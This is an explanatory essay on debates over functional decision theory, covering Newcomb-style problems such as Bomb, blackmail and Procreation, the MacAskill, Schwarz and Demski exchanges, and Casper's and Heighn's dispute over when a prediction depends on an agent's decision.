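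Demski answers that "most utility" has a clear meaning in UDT, which is the highest expected value according to the probabilities the agent had before observing anything. MacAskill objects with an example. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argues that you shouldn't order avocado because of your earlier belief. Demski agrees, but says that the best policy by your earlier beliefs was to order whichever you turned out to like. In most problems, following the best policy leads to the same act as updating on what you have learned. They lead to different acts in cases such as Bomb, where what you would do on seeing something affects how likely you are to see it.

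Demski also thinks that MacAskill concedes more than he realises by appealing to Global CDT. If we can use Global CDT to assess anything, we can use it to assess what an algorithm should output when given the description of Bomb. The output with the best effects is Left, provided that changing the output also changes the simulation. MacAskill can still say that the act of taking Left is wrong, but then he has to explain why an act can be wrong when it comes from the best output of the best procedure.

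Restricting the comparison to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, doesn't settle the dispute either. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means what would happen if the agent acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on a box whose contents the agent can't control. Demski concedes that the 2017 paper handled this badly and suggests using game trees, which show every chance event and every choice a single player faces. These trees can't represent a predictor who punishes people for their decision theory, so the unfair cases never arise. In the tree for Bomb, FDT picks the best strategy for the whole tree, while CDT requires each choice to be best from that point onwards. This makes the disagreement precise,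 but a causal decision theorist has no reason to give up that requirement.

### Schwarz's blackmail case

Bomb resembles a blackmail problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. The blackmailer can cause $1,000,000 of damage and demands $1,000 to prevent it, but she makes the threat only if she predicts that you will pay. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

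In Schwarz's example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, and you are rationally certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." This is the same situation as the second row of the Bomb table, with smaller stakes. If ruin would cost you $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer targets fewer than one in a million refusers.

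Schwarz then compares how well CDT and FDT agents do. Among people already being blackmailed, CDT agents lose a dollar and FDT agents lose everything, but among people in general, FDT agents may do better because they face fewer threats. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count this advantage, but he doubts that it shows which theory is correct. In a later comment, he suggested comparing how well the theories do across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, though he admits he can't prove it's the right one.

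He also describes a case, Procreation, in which FDT's advice seems bad even for the sort of person who follows it. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he values existing even miserably. So FDT tells him to have children, and FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents. A commenter replied that the family's history makes no sense, since every ancestor would have needed an earlier one who faced the same choice, and the chain could never have started. Schwarz answered that his cases allow for mistakes and exceptions, so they aren't impossible.

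Schwarz would rather get the benefits of refusing blackmail by changing what agents care about. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin for both himself and the blackmailer over submitting will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will learn to leave him alone. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. A commenter on a later post by Schwarz disagreed, arguing that ordinary problems of cooperation have the same structure as Newcomb's problem and are much more common than games that punish one-boxers.

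### Taking the bomb to keep a commitment

In July 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to end the stalemate by dropping the claim that taking the bomb is rational. Both sides accept that it would be good to bind yourself to refuse blackmail before anyone threatens you. Starting from there, the post proposes committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, which it calls the "great commitment". It suggests that FDT's supporters have really been studying "commitment theory", which covers when to make your future self choose irrationally, while decision theory covers which choices are rational.

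Someone who has made the great commitment pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and refuses blackmail. The post also revises Bomb so that the alternative to death is a few hours of cleaning up glitter, and the predictor specifically asked what you would do if you saw a bomb. The narrator weeps, curses the predictor and lunges for the safe box, but can't bear to betray their past self and takes the bomb.

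Under this proposal, critics of FDT can still call the final choice irrational, and they don't have to accept that anyone controls the past. FDT's supporters keep their recommendations and the claim that everyone has good reason to become the kind of agent who follows them. MacAskill could accept much of this under Global CDT, but according to the post, his view fails in situations that nobody anticipated when forming their character. The post's author doesn't fully accept the proposal and thinks the usual LessWrong view is closer to the truth.

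The proposal is most persuasive for people who committed before the predictor studied them, because they have a promise to keep. Someone who had never thought about predictors until she read the note beside the bomb has made no such promise, and making one now would only get her killed. The proposal therefore gives her no reason to take Left, but under FDT she should still take it.

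## When does a prediction depend on the agent's decision?

The predictor in Bomb simulates the agent, so it is fairly clear why FDT treats her forecast as depending on the agent's choice. Most forecasts of what people will do don't involve simulation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines one predictor who knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and another who knows how the agent has acted before. A third paints the transparent box green, because green is the agent's favourite colour and the agent will struggle not to pick it up. None of them runs anything like the agent's algorithm. They don't need to be very accurate, since one-boxers get more money on average even if the predictor does only slightly better than chance.

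FDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor and the agent compute the same function. MacAskill argues that otherwise FDT must treat the link between choice and prediction as a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and cancer in the lesion problem, and recommend taking both boxes. It would then do so in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although its supporters had offered one-boxing as a main reason to adopt it. Demski suggested that supporters could accept this result. MacAskill replied that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her prediction.

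Demski partly sympathises with the objection. FDT seems to two-box more often than its supporters would like, and Demski treats fixing this as a requirement for a finished theory. But Demski isn't sure that anyone should one-box for a predictor who knows only their nationality, and thinks even the link between nationality and decision might not be entirely a "mere" correlation. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that helps explain why they two-box. If one of them had reasoned their way to one-boxing, the others might have too, though perhaps too few to change the forecast.

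### Small changes that reverse the advice

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can flip for no good reason. Suppose a lesion makes people inclined to one-box and also, through an ordinary physical process, puts money in their box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that a person instead checks for the lesion and adds the money when she finds it. She is making a prediction, so MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to favour one-boxing, although the lesion has the same effects as before. He then imagines people in her role who understand less and less of what they are doing, and lesions that grow more complex until they resemble predictors. Somewhere between these cases, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing.

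Two commenters argued that the go-between doesn't matter, only whether the thing she looks at depends on the agent's decision procedure, which a lesion doesn't. That leaves the case of a lesion that gradually turns into a working model of the agent. A commenter responded that decisions often change abruptly when their inputs change smoothly. For example, if one of two hotels slowly raises its price, a traveller will at some point switch to the other.

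The traveller's switch is harmless because the two hotels are almost equally good at the point of the switch. The switch in Newcomb's problem is harmless for the same reason if dependence comes in degrees. Let *q* be the amount by which an output of "one-box", compared with "two-box", raises the probability that box B is full. One-boxing gains *q* × $1,000,000 in expectation and gives up $1,000, so it is better once *q* exceeds 0.001. If *q* rises smoothly from zero as the lesion becomes more like a model of the agent, the advice changes where the two options are equally good. But if two systems either compute the same function or don't, with no degrees in between, *q* jumps and MacAskill's objection stands.

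### Casper's definition

FDT's supporters had generally answered MacAskill by saying that a predictor who doesn't model the agent's decision-making relies on mere correlations. Casper thought this conceded too much. Under his second principle, a prediction depends on an agent A to the extent that it uses correlations that "cannot be confounded by my choice of what source code A runs". Confounding a correlation here means breaking it. To test for dependence, one imagines giving the agent different code and asks whether the prediction would change to match.

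Casper uses eye colour as an example of a mere correlation. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people one-box, 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and the predictor looks only at people's eyes. The agent's code then has no effect on what is in box B, so two-boxing code earns an extra $1,000 whatever the agent's eye colour, and the agent should take both boxes. A brown-eyed agent with this code breaks the correlation, and the predictor wrongly expects it to one-box.

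The verdict is the same for nationality, because new code doesn't change where anyone was born. Casper doesn't discuss the green box, where the answer depends on what counts as code. If a weakness for green is part of the code, a designer could remove it, and the predictor would then expect more restraint. If it is a fixed trait like eye colour, the agent should two-box.

The result is different when the predictor relies on past behaviour. Suppose a designer installs fixed code in an agent, and the predictor watches the agent play other Newcomb games before making her forecast. She never sees the code, but one-boxing code would have produced a record of one-boxing, and different code would have changed both the record and her forecast. The forecast therefore depends on the agent to the extent that the record reveals the code, so the agent should one-box. Casper maintained this view in *Achilles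 Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, writing in a footnote that simulating an agent from its source code is sufficient for dependence but not necessary. He also recommends smoking in the lesion problem because the agent's choice can confound the correlation between smoking and cancer.

MacAskill is right that FDT two-boxes when the predictor goes by nationality, but Casper has an answer for predictions based on past behaviour, which is one of the most common ways people predict each other. The nationality case is also a weak example of a Newcomb problem. A Scottish agent who knows that the predictor looks only at nationality already knows that the million is in the opaque box. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice gives no further evidence about what that box contains.

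The objection is stronger if the agent can't observe the trait. Bentham's Bulldog describes a predictor who checks for a gene correlated with two-boxing. An EDT agent who doesn't know whether it has the gene will take one box, while FDT is supposed to recommend taking two. But this is the smoking lesion problem with money in place of health, so anyone who thinks the agent should smoke in that problem has a reason to accept two-boxing here.

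Bentham's Bulldog also objects that FDT would distinguish between two predictors whose forecasts always agree. One checks the gene, and the other runs a simulation that errs in exactly the cases where the gene fails to match the choice. A commenter replied that FDT recommends two-boxing against both, because a simulation with that pattern of errors isn't responding to what FDT recommends. The reply is right if the simulation's forecast would match the gene whatever code the agent ran. But if the two methods just happen to have agreed so far, different code could make them disagree, and then it is reasonable to care which one the predictor uses.

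### The predictor who counts past games

On 10 January 2022 the LessWrong writer Heighn published a reply, "Critiquing Scasper's Definition of Subjunctive Dependence" (Scasper is Casper's username). Heighn liked most of the essay but thought Casper was wrong to say that past behaviour fell outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition.

In Heighn's example, the predictor has watched the agent play Newcomb's problem 100 times, and she predicts one-boxing if the agent one-boxed in more than half of those games. She has no model of the agent. But the agent uses the same decision procedure in every game, so its present choice depends on the same function as the past choices that caused her prediction. An agent that always two-boxes therefore earns $1,000 and one that always one-boxes earns $1,000,000, as in the standard problem.

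Soares pointed out to Heighn that an agent who knows how this predictor works can do better still. It can one-box just over half the time, which keeps box B full, and take both boxes in the other games. If it one-boxes in 51 of every 100 games, it averages (51 × $1,000,000 + 49 × $1,001,000) ÷ 100 = $1,000,490. The average approaches $1,000,500 as the share of one-boxing falls towards half. But a CDT agent who knew about the count from the start could do the same, because each one-boxing would help cause a full box later.

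Casper accepted the main criticism. He called his account of the original definition "an accidental strawperson" and said it was probably closer to MacAskill's version than to Yudkowsky and Soares's. In his own defence, he said that their paper gave no example showing the minimum required for dependence, and that this omission had helped prompt MacAskill's critique.

Casper still thought his definition was more practical for an agent that can change strategy. Suppose an agent has one-boxed 100 times, the predictor expects it to do so again, and the agent now wants to outwit her. Under Casper's definition, the agent should consider her forecast independent of its next choice, because it can break the pattern. He found the original definition's implications less clear. It would be odd to say that her forecasts and the agent's choices had been dependent "so far", or to wait until the last game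 to find out whether they were.

Heighn replied that the definitions agree here too. If the agent's code has changed, its old choices came from a different procedure, and the dependence is gone or at least weaker. If the code is the same but takes the record into account, it can give different outputs in different games, so the dependence is again not full. This seems right, and it undermines most of Casper's claim to have widened the definition. Casper does add a test that an agent can apply before it acts, if it knows whether its current code made its earlier choices.

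### Twins and fathers

Heighn knew of no significant problem that satisfied Casper's definition but not the original one. He also objected to the word "predictor", because dependence needn't involve forecasts. Two of Schwarz's cases contain no predictor, and they suggest that Casper's definition is narrower than the original. Casper didn't apply his definition to either case, so the verdicts on them here are extrapolations.

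In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each choose whether to confess. Under the original definition, Twinky should stay silent. Casper's test is to imagine giving Twinky code that confesses. If the clone already has a copy of the old code, she stays silent and serves ten years while Twinky goes free. The new code has broken the correlation, so Twinky should confess. The clone can reason the same way, so both confess and serve five years each, instead of the one year each they would have served if both had stayed silent.

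Casper can't have intended this result, because his essay lists twin prisoner's dilemmas among the problems where FDT recommends cooperating. He can avoid it by saying that choosing Twinky's code means choosing it everywhere it runs. But then he needs to know which systems run the same code, and his definition seemed to make that unnecessary.

The narrower reading helps Casper with Procreation, Schwarz's case in which FDT recommends that a man have children, even though this will make him less happy, because his father faced the same choice. Schwarz used the case to show that FDT evaluates the son's options by what would happen if FDT in general gave different advice, to the father as well as the son. Under Casper's definition, changing the son's code doesn't affect his father, who made his choice long ago, so the son can remain childless and be happier.

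Heighn argued in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* (2023) that Procreation is unfair to FDT. In the version Heighn considers fairer, the father followed whichever theory his son follows, so FDT agents have children and live, while CDT agents never exist. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid replied that people who face the choice still do better by following CDT, since they avoid the misery. As in Bomb, the two sides disagree about whether to count everyone who might have faced the problem or only those who do.

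A definition based on shared functions links the son to his father just as it links Twinky to her clone. Someone who thinks Twinky should stay silent and the son should remain childless therefore needs another reason to treat the cases differently. One possible reason is that the son already knows he exists, so his choice gives him no evidence about whether he was born. EDT uses this fact and gives both desired answers, but the same kind of reasoning leads it to recommend taking both boxes when they are transparent.

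### Is there a fact about which algorithm a system runs?

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that gives the same answers, except that it shows a minus sign only when the ordinary one doesn't. If the foreign sign means "negative", the foreign calculator works out each answer and then reverses its sign. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and the algorithm each one runs depends on how people interpret it. A predictor's simulation might then match the agent's algorithm under one interpretation but not another, and FDT's advice would depend on which interpretation is used.

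He acknowledges that philosophers have tried to say when a physical process carries out a computation. But most of their accounts imply that one process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as an agent's decision procedure, an FDT agent might have to suppose that the economy would change along with its choice.

One commenter answered that the choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary. If a simulation outputs "deux boîtes" instead of "two boxes", the predictor still leaves box B empty, so we should use the interpretation that bears on the payoffs. Demski agreed that a good account mustn't imply that almost everything computes almost everything, but thought we need such an account for other questions too. If suffering depends on which computations a brain performs, there must be a fact about which ones it performs.

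A comment on the 2026 critique by Bentham's Bulldog, which repeats the calculator example, offers a practical test. Two programs match if knowing the output of one helps to work out the output of the other. The commenter imagines a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's program is in the language C and its twin's is in "c", an invented language that swaps capital and small letters. The agent is in a red room and the twin is in a blue one. The agent can reason as follows:

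1. Suppose my program cooperates in my situation. There is then a step-by-step record of the computation that ends in cooperation.
2. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout leaves a valid record, so my program would also cooperate in a blue room against a twin in a red one.
3. Translating a program from C to "c" never changes what it does, so my twin cooperates.

The same steps show that if the agent defects, so does the twin. The agent therefore cooperates. This argument uses no statistics and doesn't require deciding what the two machines are "really" computing. It also suggests that the economy needn't be a problem if decoding the agent's choice from economic data takes as much work as calculating the choice directly, because knowing either the choice or the data would then be no help in finding the other.

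The proof works because an exact translation exists. There is no such translation when a human predictor has only a rough idea of someone's character, or when a person's opponent is merely similar to them. Bentham's Bulldog considers using probabilities in these cases, so that an agent would ask what it should expect if it learned that its algorithm one-boxes. But this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. The agent would abstain from smoking, because learning that its algorithm smokes would raise its estimate of its risk of having the lesion. The comment therefore settles the case of exact twins, but most real predictions lie between exact copying and the correlations FDT is supposed to ignore.

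### Can a person choose different code?

Casper's definition refers to a choice of source code, and the person drafting the Alignment Newsletter summary objected that humans have no such choice. A commenter under Heighn's post questioned whether humans have a decision function at all. A programmer can start with the idea of squaring a number and write code that does it, so in a sense the function shapes the output. Evolution didn't start with a function when it produced human brains, so on this view the function only describes what a person does or would do.

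Casper replies that people can adopt new habits, which lets us apply his test without settling that question. If someone starts keeping her promises, people who watch her will come to expect it, so their later forecasts depend on the habit she chose, though forecasts based on her earlier conduct don't. A commenter on Casper's essay pointed out that an agent that has just switched from CDT to EDT still has a CDT agent's history. A predictor who relies on past behaviour will either misjudge the agent or realise that it is the kind that switches decision theories. A predictor who realises this may try to push the agent into adopting code that the predictor can exploit.

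Casper agreed, and added that a correlation can hold firmly among the agents a predictor usually meets even if a particular designer can break it. The same forecasting method might therefore depend on most people's decisions but not on those of someone who has learned to defeat it. This matters to someone who has one-boxed 100 times and is tempted to take both boxes once. If the temptation is new, her record doesn't reflect it, and she can probably leave with $1,001,000. But her record would already show the temptation if she would have given in to it in earlier games.
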